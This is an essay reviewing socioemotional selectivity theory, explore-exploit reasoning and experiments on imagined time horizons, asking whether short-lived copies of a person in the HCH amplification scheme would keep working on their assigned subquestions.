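# Socioemotional selectivity theory: how a short time horizon changes people's goals, and whether a short-lived copy would keep working

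## The theory and the question about short-lived copies

Socioemotional selectivity theory (SST) is a theory of how people's goals change with the amount of time they think they have left. Laura Carstensen, a psychologist at Stanford University, proposed it in the early 1990s. She argues that people who see a long future ahead prioritize learning, exploring and meeting new people, while people who see an ending coming turn to what matters to them emotionally now. Psychologists have mostly used the theory to explain why older and younger adults want different things.

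The theory is also relevant to a thought experiment from AI safety. In HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of themselves, and each copy may exist for only minutes or hours. If a short future changes what people care about, it might also change whether such a copy keeps working on its part.

### Goals and the time left to pursue them

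Older people report feeling rather well, although old age brings losses of health, work and friends. In *Hour Glass Half Full or Half Empty*, Strough, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2016) call this by its usual name, the well-being paradox. They note that average emotional well-being holds steady or even improves through adulthood and declines only in the 70s or 80s. Some of the evidence comes from a study by Carstensen's laboratory, described in Stanford's *Research Overview*. Adults of all ages reported their emotions at five random moments a day for a week, then did the same five and ten years later. Their emotional lives became more positive and more stable with age, even after the researchers accounted for personality, physical health, verbal fluency and demographic differences.

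Carstensen starts from the fact that people keep track of their lifetime and set goals with some sense of how long they have to reach them. The rival explanation is that people decline with age, so that old people have fewer friends, for instance, because friends die and getting out becomes harder. Liao and Carstensen (2018), in *Future Time Perspective*, answer that social networks shrink gradually, and fastest in people's 30s and 40s, long before old age could be the cause. According to SST, people choose to let acquaintances go so they can spend more time with the people closest to them, and they feel better from day to day because they arrange their lives around what is satisfying now.

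The best-known statement of the theory, *Taking time seriously* (Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles, 1999), sorts social motives into two classes. Knowledge goals involve learning, exploring and meeting new people, and most of their benefit comes later. Emotionally meaningful goals are rewarding as people pursue them, or "realized in the doing", as Liao and Carstensen put it. A student who spends an evening introducing herself to strangers at a conference may wait years for any benefit, while someone who spends it with an old friend benefits that same evening. People put knowledge goals first when they see their time as open-ended, and emotional goals first when they see it as limited.

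According to Stanford, SST holds that people have the same core goals throughout adulthood, including attachment, control, practical needs and emotional gratification, and that only the relative importance of these goals changes. One dying man who learns Italian therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it would count against it if people with little time left were generally at least as keen to learn Italian as everyone else.

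Carstensen's 1995 version of the theory had a third class, self-concept goals, which concern developing and maintaining a sense of who one is. Liao and Carstensen explain that the Stanford group dropped this class because they could not distinguish such goals empirically from emotionally meaningful ones. This is one reason to expect the remaining emotional class to be broad.

The theory holds that people's goals change with how much time they think they have left, rather than with age itself. Older people usually have less time left and know it. "It's about the perception of time", Carstensen told an audience of psychologists in a talk reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bring the Family Address*. A 25-year-old who is about to emigrate, or who has just had a grave diagnosis, should therefore start to show the priorities of a much older person. A 75-year-old who comes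 to expect another 20 good years should start to show those of a younger person. Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles reported that social goals change in both younger and older people when their time is limited, and experimenters have since tested this by shortening and lengthening the time people expect to have.

The theory applies to copies only because it explains people's goals by how much time they think they have left, not by their age. A copy of a 30-year-old has 30 years of memories and perhaps an hour to live. A theory of ageing would treat it as a 30-year-old, while under SST the remaining hour is what matters.

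### Measuring a time horizon

A person's time horizon is how much time they believe remains, in life or before some other ending such as a graduation or a move. Future time perspective is the closely related sense of the future as open or limited, and psychologists usually measure it with a ten-item scale that Carstensen wrote with Frieder Lang. People rate how true each item is of them, from 1 (very untrue) to 7 (very true). Korlat, Ristl and Nikitin (2024), in *Generativity across adulthood*, quote items such as "Many opportunities await me in the future" and "I have the sense that time is running out". Researchers reverse the scores on the last three items and take the average, so a high score means a long horizon. Researchers can use the scores to compare people's horizons, but the scale has no cut-off below which a horizon counts as short.

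Older people tend to feel they have less time left, but age doesn't fully determine perceived time. Among the 115 people aged 18 to 85 whom Korlat and colleagues recruited in and around Vienna, the correlation between age and future time perspective was −0.68, meaning age accounts for a little under half of the variation in the scores. Some 70-year-olds feel that time is running out, while others feel they have plenty, so researchers can test whether perceived time matters separately from age.

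The scale may be measuring two things, though. Strough and colleagues gave it to 3,933 American adults aged 18 to 93 and found that two dimensions, a focus on future opportunities and a focus on limited time, fitted the answers better than one. A person can score high on both. In this sample, people focused more on opportunities until about age 60, when their focus began to shift towards limited time.

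Strough and colleagues also asked how much people dwelt on negative events, and here the results are awkward for SST. If a short horizon makes people look after their feelings, those who focus on limited time should be better at letting bad events go. They reported more preoccupation with them. Older adults did report less preoccupation than younger ones, but this link with age grew stronger once the researchers controlled for perceived time, which suggests that something other than a short horizon is helping older people. (The survey took a single snapshot, so it is also possible that brooding makes time feel short.)

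Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge several studies in which a more limited future time perspective was not associated with better emotional well-being, and some in which it was associated with worse. Carstensen, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *What's time got to do with it*, respond that the existing scales miss what matters, how much people come to value the time they have left, and they offer a new Appreciation of Remaining Time scale to measure this. They may be right, but they proposed the new scale after the old one gave unwelcome results, and it needs testing by researchers with less stake in the answer.

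This dispute has limited bearing on copies, because what a copy wants to do with its hour matters more than whether it is happy. The claim that a short horizon reorders people's goals is separate from the claim that the reordering makes them happier, and the findings on well-being count mainly against the second.

### What "emotionally meaningful" means

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an emotionally meaningful goal, which makes it hard to say what a copy would want. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed the empirical articles since 1992 that drew their hypotheses from SST and found seven kinds of goal under that label.

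| Kind of goal | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Pro-hedonic | Preferring the positive to the negative |
| Pro-closeness | Preferring emotional closeness in relationships |
| Prosocial and generativity | Being more motivated to contribute to others |
| Social | Giving the social side of life more importance |
| Emotional | Giving the emotional side of life more importance |
| Self-maintenance | Being more motivated by goals that are one's own and worth pursuing for themselves |
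| Meaningfulness | Giving more importance to whether something is meaningful |

The pro-hedonic goal, roughly the wish to feel good, is the most common of these in the literature, but it fits the ordinary sense of "meaningful" least well. Watching a comedy serves this goal much better than sitting up with a grieving friend, yet most people would call the evening with the friend more meaningful.

*When Important Goals Collide* (Fung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when these kinds of goal conflict. In the study, 144 older adults (average age about 68) and 130 younger adults (average age 24) read hypothetical scenarios. Some scenarios offered a choice between a helpful but less enjoyable activity and a pleasant one that did less for others. Older adults leaned towards helping, while younger adults showed no such tendency. In other scenarios, participants could help other people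 at their own family's expense or benefit their family at other people's expense. Older adults again put helping others first, which is surprising because SST researchers often use a preference for family as a sign of the shift.

The choices were imagined, so participants gave up nothing by being generous. The comparison was also between age groups, so it does not isolate the effect of a short horizon. Still, the result is reason enough to be wary of the simple reading of SST, in which people with little time left just do whatever feels nice.

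It is also unclear whether a short horizon strengthens people's wish to help when the benefits will come after they are gone. Psychologists call concern for future generations generativity. Korlat and colleagues found that older people scored higher on it, as one might expect if generativity is an emotionally meaningful goal. In the same statistical model, however, people with a longer future time perspective also scored higher. Earlier studies had found conflicting results, and Korlat and colleagues describe the question as open.

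A copy working through a dry piece of reasoning gets little pleasure from it and no company. The work does help somebody, but the copy won't be there to see the result. So SST could predict that the copy will either drift away from the work or keep at it, depending on which row of the table its motives fall under.

### HCH and its copies

HCH comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in January 2016, asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy of Hugh, and so on down. Written as a definition, it refers to itself:

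HCH(*Q*) = the answer Hugh gives to question *Q* when he can put further questions to HCH.

Christiano wanted to define "a human's enlightened judgment", and he thought this specification was the best precise one available, though it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build the perfect machine, so a buildable version replaces it with an algorithm that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm.

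Christiano and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned a related idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A human picks out useful subquestions, copies of the current AI model answer them, and the human combines their answers into an overall one. The model then learns from the human and the copies working together. Part of the method's appeal is that it relies on human judgement, because for many questions the only standard for a good answer is implicit in how a person weighs the subanswers.

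Richard Kennaway pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that HCH might never produce an answer. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the imitated Hugh will do the same, and so on forever. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this depends on Hugh's habits. If Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest into smaller ones, the process should end.

In Vaniver's example, Hugh wants to prove a conjecture and cannot, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller lemmas, A, B and C. He asks the machine for each one separately. The copy of Hugh that receives lemma A is stuck too, but sees that A would follow from three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac, and sends those down. The copy that receives Aa sees how to prove it, writes out the proof and is finished. The proof goes back up to the copy working on A, which uses it to settle A or asks for more. A copy can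 also report that it got nowhere.

The copy with Aa may have no idea what the original conjecture was. This is by design in factored cognition, the research programme that grew up around these ideas. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a nonprofit that worked on the programme, describes the aim as solving difficult problems through small contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture".

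Christiano's definition puts no limit on how long each copy can think, but attempts to make it concrete do. In the comments under his post, Rafael Harth treats the time per person as adjustable and uses an hour as his example. Another commenter asked Christiano to imagine ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to pass down. Christiano guessed that this could be roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies could also pass along references to larger material, and added that most people are less optimistic. If every copy used all its questions, this arrangement would involve about 1.1 billion copies, each working for no more than a day, for a total of about three million years of thought.

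Ought's thought experiment uses an even shorter time. A person has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies, each of which also experiences 15 minutes. One layer of copies can add up to 25 hours of thinking. Small tasks also served Ought's goal of training machine-learning systems on human deliberation, because the only concrete way it knew to get suitable data was to record people reasoning in explicit steps on many such tasks. In a scheme like this, each copy exists to answer one question and has nothing more to do once it has returned its answer.

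Ought adds that the copies are "just as capable and motivated as you are". Their capability is hard to dispute, since a copy of Hugh knows what Hugh knows, but their motivation is an assumption. Hugh goes home after his 15 minutes, while a copy that understands its situation knows that it will exist only for those 15 minutes. Kennaway raised the question of whether a copy would understand this when he asked if the copy at a given level knows which level it is on. Vaniver suggested that Hugh pass down numbers showing how finely the question has been divided. The numbers were meant to help with questions that depend on each other in a circle, but a copy that received them could work out fairly easily that it was a copy.

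A perfect imitation of Hugh would include his lapses. If Hugh, in the copy's position, would put the lemma aside and think about his daughter, the machine returns whatever he had by then, and the copy above has to build on it. HCH therefore depends on engagement, meaning continued effort and attention on the assigned subquestion. It is not enough for the copy to say, if asked, that it would rather work on the lemma.

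Suppose a copy of Hugh receives lemma Aa to prove. It knows that it is a copy, that it will be gone within the hour, and that someone else will use the proof. Does it keep working?

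## Why less time should make learning worth less

A copy of Hugh that proves lemma Aa learns something it will never use again. People face a milder version of this when they consider learning something late in life or late in a job, because the effort comes now and the benefit depends on how often they will use what they learn. SST rests on this kind of reasoning. Part of it is simple arithmetic, which also shows when someone with no time left should still explore.

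### From limited time to different goals

Anyone who sets out to become a surgeon assumes, at least vaguely, that they will have years to train and then to practise. Someone who learns a language likewise puts up with months of dull vocabulary first and benefits over the following decades.

Liao and Carstensen write that young people can easily set aside the knowledge that they will die. Because their time seems unlimited, they prepare to make a place for themselves in a complicated world, and it makes sense for them to make the effort up front. Later in life, the same effort brings fewer years of benefit. Goals that are rewarding while people pursue them don't lose value in this way. An evening with an old friend can be worth as much to someone with a month left as to someone with 40 years. As time gets shorter, seeing the friend therefore becomes a higher priority relative to learning,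 even if the person likes him no more than before.

The same activity can serve either kind of goal, depending on when the reward comes. A retired engineer who studies Italian because she enjoys the grammar gets her reward on the evening she studies, so a short future gives her no reason to stop. A colleague who studies it for a posting in Milan would lose that motive if the company cancelled the posting. A short-lived copy of a mathematician who likes proving lemmas would be in the engineer's position.

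### The value of finding out

Suppose a person has a safe option that yields a reward of 0.5 every time they use it. An untried option has a 1 in 10 chance of yielding 1 every time, and otherwise it always yields 0. A single try reveals which.

The untried option pays 0.1 on average the first time, so trying it costs 0.4 compared with staying safe. If it turns out to be worthless, the person goes back to the safe option and loses nothing more. If it turns out to be excellent, every later use pays 1 instead of 0.5. That is an extra 0.5 with a 1 in 10 chance, or 0.05 on average for each later use. With *n* later uses:

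expected net gain from trying = 0.05*n* − 0.4

This is positive only if more than 8 later uses remain.

| Later uses remaining | Expected cost now | Expected gain later | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.0 | +4.6 |

Exploring fails nine times in ten here, however long the horizon, and each failure loses the person 0.5. A long horizon helps because it makes the one success in ten large enough to outweigh the nine failures.

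If the safe option pays *s* and the untried one has a chance *p* of always paying 1, trying it is worthwhile when *n* is greater than (*s* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *s*)), provided *p* is smaller than *s*. If *p* is larger than *s*, the new option has the higher expected payoff even on the first try, so the person should try it even if they will never get to choose again. A dying person, for example, still has good reason to order a new dish that sounds better than their usual one. A short horizon therefore discourages exploration only when the first try has a lower expected payoff than the safe option.

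By the same formula, a better safe option makes exploring harder to justify. If the safe option yields 0.8 instead of 0.5, the person needs more than 35 later uses to justify exploring, up from 8. People in their seventies have had decades to find restaurants and friends they like, so they should explore less than people in their twenties even if both groups had the same time left.

Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, gives two reasons why a learner should start by exploring and gradually settle down. The learner knows less at the start, and as time passes there are fewer chances left to use what exploration turned up. Because people gain knowledge as their remaining time shrinks, it is hard to attribute a difference between old and young to time horizon alone.

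Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, applies the same reasoning to searching among ideas. A person can make small changes to an idea that already works and quickly get something good enough. Or they can try unlikely ideas, most of which waste time, though one may be much better than anything close to the starting point. I expect this choice to matter a good deal for an abstract question.

Someone with ten minutes to find a proof may work hard for all ten and try only familiar methods. So a copy that explores less has not necessarily stopped working.

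### Whose later uses count

So far the person who finds out is also the person who benefits. Suppose instead that the finder can pass the result to other people, who will use it 100 times between them. Their expected gain is 100 × 0.05, or 5. Let *w* be the weight the finder gives to their gain, where 0 is indifference and 1 means caring about it as much as about the finder's own. Then:

expected net gain from trying = 0.05*n* + 5*w* − 0.4

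A finder with no later uses of their own should still explore if *w* is greater than 0.08, which means caring about the others' gain only about a twelfth as much as about their own. If *w* is 0.05, a finder should explore only if they have more than three later uses of their own, and otherwise stay with the safe option.

If the finder cares about whoever will use the answer, the time horizon that matters is therefore the user's. The copy proving lemma Aa won't use the proof later, but the copy working on lemma A is waiting for it. We can't work out by arithmetic how much one copy would care about another.

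The low threshold depends on the others staying with the safe option unless someone tells them the result. Suppose the result goes to a single person with 100 uses, who would otherwise have tried the new option straight away. The finder spares that person any loss on the first try and gets them the benefit one use sooner. This is worth only 0.45 instead of 5, so *w* has to exceed 0.89. A copy that believed five other copies were working on the same lemma would similarly have much less reason to make an effort.

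There is also a free-rider problem. If 100 people each have one use, the group gains 4.55 on average when one of them goes first and reports back, but each would rather someone else went first. Gopnik points out that honeybees divide this labour between scouts and workers, and that human societies may do something similar with shamans and scientists. She argues that childhood avoids the problem because the child who explores becomes the adult who benefits. Copies of Hugh fall somewhere between these cases, because they share his memories and values, but the copy that explores is gone before anyone uses the result.

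### Counting the choices that remain

People explore more when they have more choices left, at least in a simple gambling game. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) tested this with the horizon task in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*. Thirty-one Princeton students, with an average age just under 20, each played 320 short games. In each game, the student chose between two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payouts varied around an average that stayed fixed during the game, and one machine had a higher average than the other.

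The researchers dictated the first four plays. In some games the student had to play one machine once and the other three times, and in others each machine twice. The student then had either one free choice or six, and could see on the screen how many. People left to themselves keep playing the machine that gives more points, so they end up knowing most about the machine they like best, and it is hard to tell whether they are choosing for points or for information. Dictating the first four plays let the researchers separate these two motives on the first free choice.

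*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a later study with the same task, explains why the number of choices should matter. A player with six choices left can use what they learn from the first in the other five, but a player with only one left has no later choice in which to use it. Comparing the same person's short and long games also controls for how much that person likes or dislikes the unfamiliar.

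Wilson and colleagues described each choice with a small model. A machine's value to the player is its average payout so far, plus an "information bonus" if the player has tried it less than the other machine. The bonus is in points, so it measures how many points the player would give up to learn about the less familiar machine. The model also includes decision noise, or how erratic the choices are. Noise can also help the player explore, because someone who chooses somewhat at random will sometimes find a better machine.

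The information bonus rose in the longer games for 25 of the 30 students in the analysis, and decision noise rose for 28. With six choices left, students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. The best possible bonus is 0 points with one choice left and 3 points with six, according to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025). So the students were right to raise the bonus in longer games, but they raised it too much.

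*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020) reports that how much people discount later rewards is correlated with how much they deliberately seek information, but not with how randomly they choose. That makes sense, since deliberate information seeking is the kind of exploration that gives up points now for points later.

The horizon task is good evidence that the number of remaining choices affects exploration, because the researchers set that number and compared each student's choices in shorter and longer games. But the end of a game mattered little, since the student went on to the next one and nothing in the game was emotionally meaningful. The results support SST's reasoning that learning is worth less when less time remains, but they don't test its claim about emotional goals.

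Having fewer chances to use what they learn doesn't fully explain why older people explore less, because the difference remains when everyone has the same number of choices. In a later study, Phelps and colleagues gave the task to 157 adults aged 65 to 74 and 141 aged 18 to 30. Both groups had a larger information bonus with six choices left than with one, but the older group's bonus was lower in both kinds of game. The older adults still did no worse, choosing the better machine 76.3% of the time, against 75.1% for the younger adults.

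*Differential Impacts of Healthy Cognitive Aging on Directed and Random Exploration* (Mizell, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in an earlier analysis of 51 of these older adults and 32 younger ones. About 26% of the older adults showed almost no information seeking. They avoided the less familiar machine even when it was clearly the better choice, and they scored worse. The remaining older adults did about as well as the young. Because the two studies share participants, they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

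The number of choices left in the game cannot explain the gap between the age groups, since it was the same for both. Phelps and colleagues mention SST as one possible explanation, because older people may prefer certain, immediate rewards when they have less life left. Another is that exploring takes mental control, which becomes harder with age. Spreng and Turner (2021) also suggest accumulated knowledge, although a lifetime's knowledge can't be much help with a slot machine that nobody has seen before. Comparing age groups cannot distinguish between these explanations. Mata, Wilke and Czienskowski (2013), in *Foraging across the life span*, also found a trend towards less exploration with age in two foraging tasks, one that involved searching an external environment and one that involved searching memory.

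### What the arithmetic leaves out

Someone who followed only the arithmetic would try fewer new things as time ran short and settle for the best of what they already knew. That might be an evening with their family, but it might equally be television or crosswords. In the example, the safe option yields 0.5 however little time is left, and only the value of learning changes.

SST also holds that as people's time horizons shrink, their preferences themselves move towards present emotional meaning (Carstensen and Reynolds, 2022). Carstensen and Reynolds say that economists and psychologists have traditionally treated a person's preferences about present and future as stable. Carstensen and Reynolds also argue that goals direct attention, so people with less time turn away from negative information and towards positive information. Psychologists call this pattern the positivity effect when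 it appears in older adults.

Many choices cannot show whether SST is right about this extra step. Suppose a woman with little time left spends the evening with an old friend instead of going to a party full of strangers. SST predicts that, but so does the arithmetic, because the benefits of meeting strangers mostly come later. Researchers have often inferred people's goals from choices between familiar and new company, and those tests have this weakness. A better test would offer two options whose benefits come the same evening, such as dinner with her brother and a concert she would enjoy just as much. A shorter future should not affect her choice on the arithmetic alone, but it should make her more likely to choose dinner if SST's stronger claim is right.

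Attention to bad news would be another good test. A person with one day left has as much use as anyone for unwelcome information about that day, so a short horizon doesn't make that information less valuable. A copy that had begun to avoid unpleasant discoveries would be bad at proving a lemma, because much of that work is looking for mistakes in its own proof. Extending the positivity effect that far is speculative, since a flaw in a proof is very different from a sad photograph or an upsetting memory.

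On a weaker reading of SST, preferences hardly change. Close relationships and pleasant evenings may be the best immediate rewards most people know, so people choose them once the long-term rewards drop away. On this reading, a copy of someone who loves mathematics would keep doing mathematics. On the stronger reading, its interest in mathematics would have to compete with a growing wish for closeness or calm. Liao and Carstensen suggest that people may suffer if their goals shift and their circumstances give them no chance to pursue the new ones, which could happen to a copy working alone on a lemma.

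Being in a hurry is also different from having a short time horizon. The arithmetic counts later uses of what is learned and doesn't include how rushed a person feels. Liao and Carstensen describe a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which seminary students were on their way to give a lecture on the Good Samaritan. Students in a hurry were far less likely to help a man slumped in an alley, though they had no less time left to live than the others. A copy with 15 minutes to work might be both rushed and short of time in SST's sense, and the two could push it in different directions.

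### Acts worth doing for themselves

Jochen Brandtstädter and Klaus Rothermund offer a different account of what people turn to when their time is short. In *Intentionality and Time in Human Development and Aging* (2003), the two psychologists describe time as both a resource for action and a source of meaning. People need time to reach their goals and to make up for losses along the way. But their projects also get much of their meaning from the future they lead to, and can seem pointless if they lose that connection.

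Most people judge many of their actions by what those actions will bring them later. Brandtstädter and Rothermund write that this way of judging "becomes questionable when no personal future remains". A person near the end of life can still judge whether something is worth doing, but only by values that reach beyond their own life.

In *Final Decentrations*, Brandtstädter, Rothermund and colleagues (2010) used this idea to predict that as people's remaining lifetime shrinks, goals they value for their own sake should gain priority over goals that serve their future benefit. They call the first kind "value-rational", the sociologist Max Weber's term for acts that people do because they believe in them, whatever the outcome.

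Brandtstädter and colleagues ran four studies. One compared the goals of 359 people aged 35 to 84. Another, with 371 people, tested whether focusing participants on death and dying would produce the same shift the researchers expected from age. Two smaller experiments, with 50 and 86 participants, repeated and extended this test, and looked at whether the effect depended on how readily people adjust their goals. The researchers conclude that a sense of shrinking lifetime helps people let go of self-centred concerns.

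The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the age comparison, but thinking about death may do more than make the future seem short. It could also remind people of funerals, religion or what others will say about them, and any of these might make them temporarily less selfish.

Brandtstädter agrees with SST that a short future makes long-term personal rewards less motivating, but differs on what replaces them. SST researchers look mainly for rewards that people feel now, and Fung and Fung found that they most often look for pleasant ones. For Brandtstädter, what people do instead need not be pleasant, and its purpose may lie entirely outside their own lives. This easily explains why a man with a few weeks left to live might spend a tedious day putting a charity's accounts in order, which would be hard to explain with a theory about feeling good.

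The two accounts therefore suggest different conclusions about lemma Aa. A copy that cared about the proof only for the sake of Hugh's career would have no reason left to finish it, but one that thought a sound proof was worth having, or that the person waiting for it deserved a careful answer, would have as much reason as before.

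## Experiments in which people imagine having less time

Psychologists can't change how long people have left to live, so they ask people to imagine a shorter or longer future and then look at what they choose. This is artificial, but it rules out explanations that a comparison of old and young people can't. Because the researchers decide who imagines which future, failing health or accumulated knowledge can't explain the differences in people's choices.

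### Half an hour with one of three people

The standard task comes from a 1990 study by Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen. People imagine that they have half an hour free, with nothing pressing to do, and want to spend it with someone. They can choose a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance they seem to have a lot in common with, or an author whose book they have read. The relative offers closeness straight away. The acquaintance might become a friend and the author might teach them something, so researchers treat both choices as serving knowledge goals. Researchers usually count only how many people pick the relative.

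Jiang and Carstensen (2023) report in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* that young adults typically spread their choices evenly over the three people, while older adults tend to choose the relative. The researchers gave the task to 490 Americans in June 2021, changing the meeting to an online chat. Among those aged 18 to 35, 51% chose the relative, compared with 71% of those aged 60 or over.

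Fredrickson and Carstensen found that younger people answered much as older people do when they imagined circumstances that limited their future. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, then moved people's horizons in both directions, in the United States and in Hong Kong. In one scenario, participants would emigrate within a few weeks. In another, they would enjoy 20 more years of life in fairly good health. When the researchers said nothing about time, older people preferred the familiar person and younger people did not. With the move ahead of them, younger people preferred the familiar person too. With 20 extra years, older people lost their preference. (The same paper reports surveys from around the time of Hong Kong's handover to China in 1997, a real ending that residents could see coming.)

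The older people's answers are more informative. If they had chosen relatives because strangers tire them or because they struggle to remember new names, imagining a medical breakthrough should have made little difference to their choice. They had also just imagined good news, so they were not seeking comfort after a reminder of death.

The imagined move is harder to interpret. Someone who emigrates in three weeks may live another 60 years but has little time left with the people around them. A woman about to leave for Canada has reason to spend a free half hour with her brother because she soon won't be able to, even if she cares no more about closeness in general than she did before. She also has little time left to benefit from a new friendship at home.

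The preference for close company may also depend on how tired people are. Segerstrom, Geiger and colleagues (2016), in *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults*, ran one experiment with 101 younger adults and another with 42 younger and 39 older adults. They varied how much time people imagined having and how tired they were from controlling themselves ("self-regulatory fatigue"). Rested participants who imagined limited time showed the usual shift from knowledgeable partners towards close ones, but tired participants did not. In the second experiment, tired younger adults preferred close partners however much time they imagined having, while tired older adults were more evenly divided.

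If this is right, people need to make some effort to match their choices to the time they have left, and they fall back on habit when tired. But other psychologists have had trouble reproducing effects of self-regulatory fatigue, so the finding about tired people is less secure than the finding about rested ones.

In the task, people choose how to spend free time "with no pressing commitment". This opening condition is the task's most important feature for the question about copies. A copy of Hugh might also have half an hour, but it has a lemma to prove in that time and somebody waiting for the proof. People who would rather see a relative than an author on a free evening may still finish their work first.

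### Familiar colleagues or new ones

A workplace version of the choice is closer to a copy's situation. Gärtner and Hertel (2017), in *Future Time Perspective in Occupational Teams*, asked 454 working members of a German online panel, aged 18 to 67, to imagine that their company was reorganizing. They could stay in their team, where the tasks were clear and they knew their colleagues well, or join a new team of strangers, where they might learn something and improve their career prospects.

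Everyone first answered without any information about time, then answered again under each of two scenarios, in random order. In one, the government had just raised the retirement age by ten years and improved health protection at work. In the other, the company was bankrupt and would lay everyone off in a year, although there was enough work to keep them busy until then.

| Imagined situation | Chose the familiar team |
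|---|---|
| No information about time | 46% |
| Retirement ten years later | 49% |
| Lay-off in one year | 62% |

Imagining a coming lay-off raised the share of workers who chose the familiar team by 16 percentage points, as SST predicts. SST also predicts that imagining ten extra years of work would make the new team more attractive, but it made almost no difference. The workers' real age was almost unrelated to their choice, with a correlation of 0.02 or 0.03 in each of the three situations.

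A bankruptcy changes more than the time workers have left at a company. It also makes career prospects there worth little, and people who have just heard that they will lose their jobs may want their friends around them. But a worker who will need a new job in a year has a good reason to learn something new, and 38% did choose the new team.

The percentages and the correlation of 0.16 between the first choice and the choice under lay-off imply that about 30% of the workers switched to the familiar team and about 14% switched away from it. Some of this switching is probably noise, since about 8% also left the familiar team when retirement moved back. Still, the workers varied a lot, so the average is a poor guide to what one person, such as Hugh, would do.

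Both options in this experiment were work. Most people who imagined the end of the job preferred work they already knew how to do, with people they already knew. Gärtner and Hertel did not ask whether participants would do that work less carefully. A copy that made the same choice would stick to familiar proof methods.

### Goals that people name themselves

In *The Effect of Future Time Perspective on Emotions and Personal Goals*, Man and Turliuc (2024) let people name their own goals instead of offering a list, which would have meant deciding in advance what each option meant. They recruited 60 adults aged 20 to 35 and 60 aged 65 to 85 in Romania and saw each of them alone. Each participant imagined having some free time with a family member of their choice and talked for two minutes about their most important goal as if to that person.

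After a one-minute break, half the participants in each age group imagined that an experimental drug had lengthened their life by about 20 years, and the other half imagined that it had shortened their life by about 10 years. In both scenarios they would be in reasonably good health. They then chose a relative and described a goal again. Two coders sorted the goals into five kinds and agreed closely.

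| Kind of goal | Young: no change | Young: ten years fewer | Young: 20 years more | Old: no change | Old: ten years fewer | Old: 20 years more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 10% |
| Well-being | 1.7% | 43.3% | 10% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Support for others | 15% | 36.7% | 46.7% | 28.3% | 20% | 43.3% |
| House | 13.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
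| Arrangements for death | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

Among young adults, knowledge goals fell from 70% to 13.3% when they imagined a shorter life. Much of this fall may have nothing to do with time, because participants always answered first without imagining any change. A young man who has just spent two minutes describing his plan to retrain as a nurse may well talk about something else when the researcher asks him again a minute later. Knowledge goals also fell among young adults who imagined gaining 20 years, which SST does not explain.

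Comparing the two changed futures with each other is fairer, because everyone in them was answering for the second time. Of the 30 young adults who imagined a longer life, 13 named a knowledge goal, compared with 4 of the 30 who imagined a shorter one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 50. So imagining a shorter life probably made learning less of a priority, although groups of 30 are too small to tell by how much.

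Young adults who imagined a shorter life mostly named goals for their own well-being instead, such as travel for relaxation, pleasant reading and stronger family ties (13 people, against 3 with a longer life). Eleven people named helping others with a shorter life, and 14 did with a longer one. That difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the hope that a short-lived copy would care more about being useful. People named helping others much more often in both imagined futures than at the start, though again this may only be because they were answering a second time.

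Ten of the 30 older adults who imagined a shorter life wanted to get their affairs in order, a goal that SST researchers had not included in their categories. They mentioned making a will clear, collecting the documents for a property, or telling the family what to do after the funeral. One planned to build a grave near their parents' grave and make sure that the family understood why. Much of this is tedious paperwork that benefits others only after the person has died, so it is closer to a copy's position than an evening with friends is. It also fits Brandtstädter's account better than it fits a theory about feeling good.

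The young participants' responses are puzzling because the imagined cut in their lifetime was modest. They were on average in their late 20s, so even after losing ten years most of them could expect to live for decades. A three-year degree would still be well worth taking, and if people value learning by how much they can use it later, their goals should hardly change. One possibility is that even a modest cut changes what people want, which would support the stronger reading of SST. Another is that imagining a drug that takes ten years off their life makes people think and talk about death and family for the next few minutes. The participants were also talking as if to a relative, which makes family matters a natural subject.

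Man and Turliuc excluded 18 of the 138 people who completed the procedure because their comments did not show that they had understood the change in their lifetime. The other 120 had used phrases such as "shortened life" or "more time to live". This exclusion ensures that the participants understood the scenario, but it also selects people who were thinking aloud about time and were therefore most likely to choose a goal that matched the time they imagined having.

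Other experiments with open-ended questions have had mixed results. Man and Turliuc cite Chu, Grühn and Holland (2018), who had people write a "bucket list" of things to do before they die and found that a limited time horizon also moved younger people towards the usual goals of older people. But Man and Turliuc also cite a 2020 paper by Helene Fung and others in which time horizon changed goals only among older adults.

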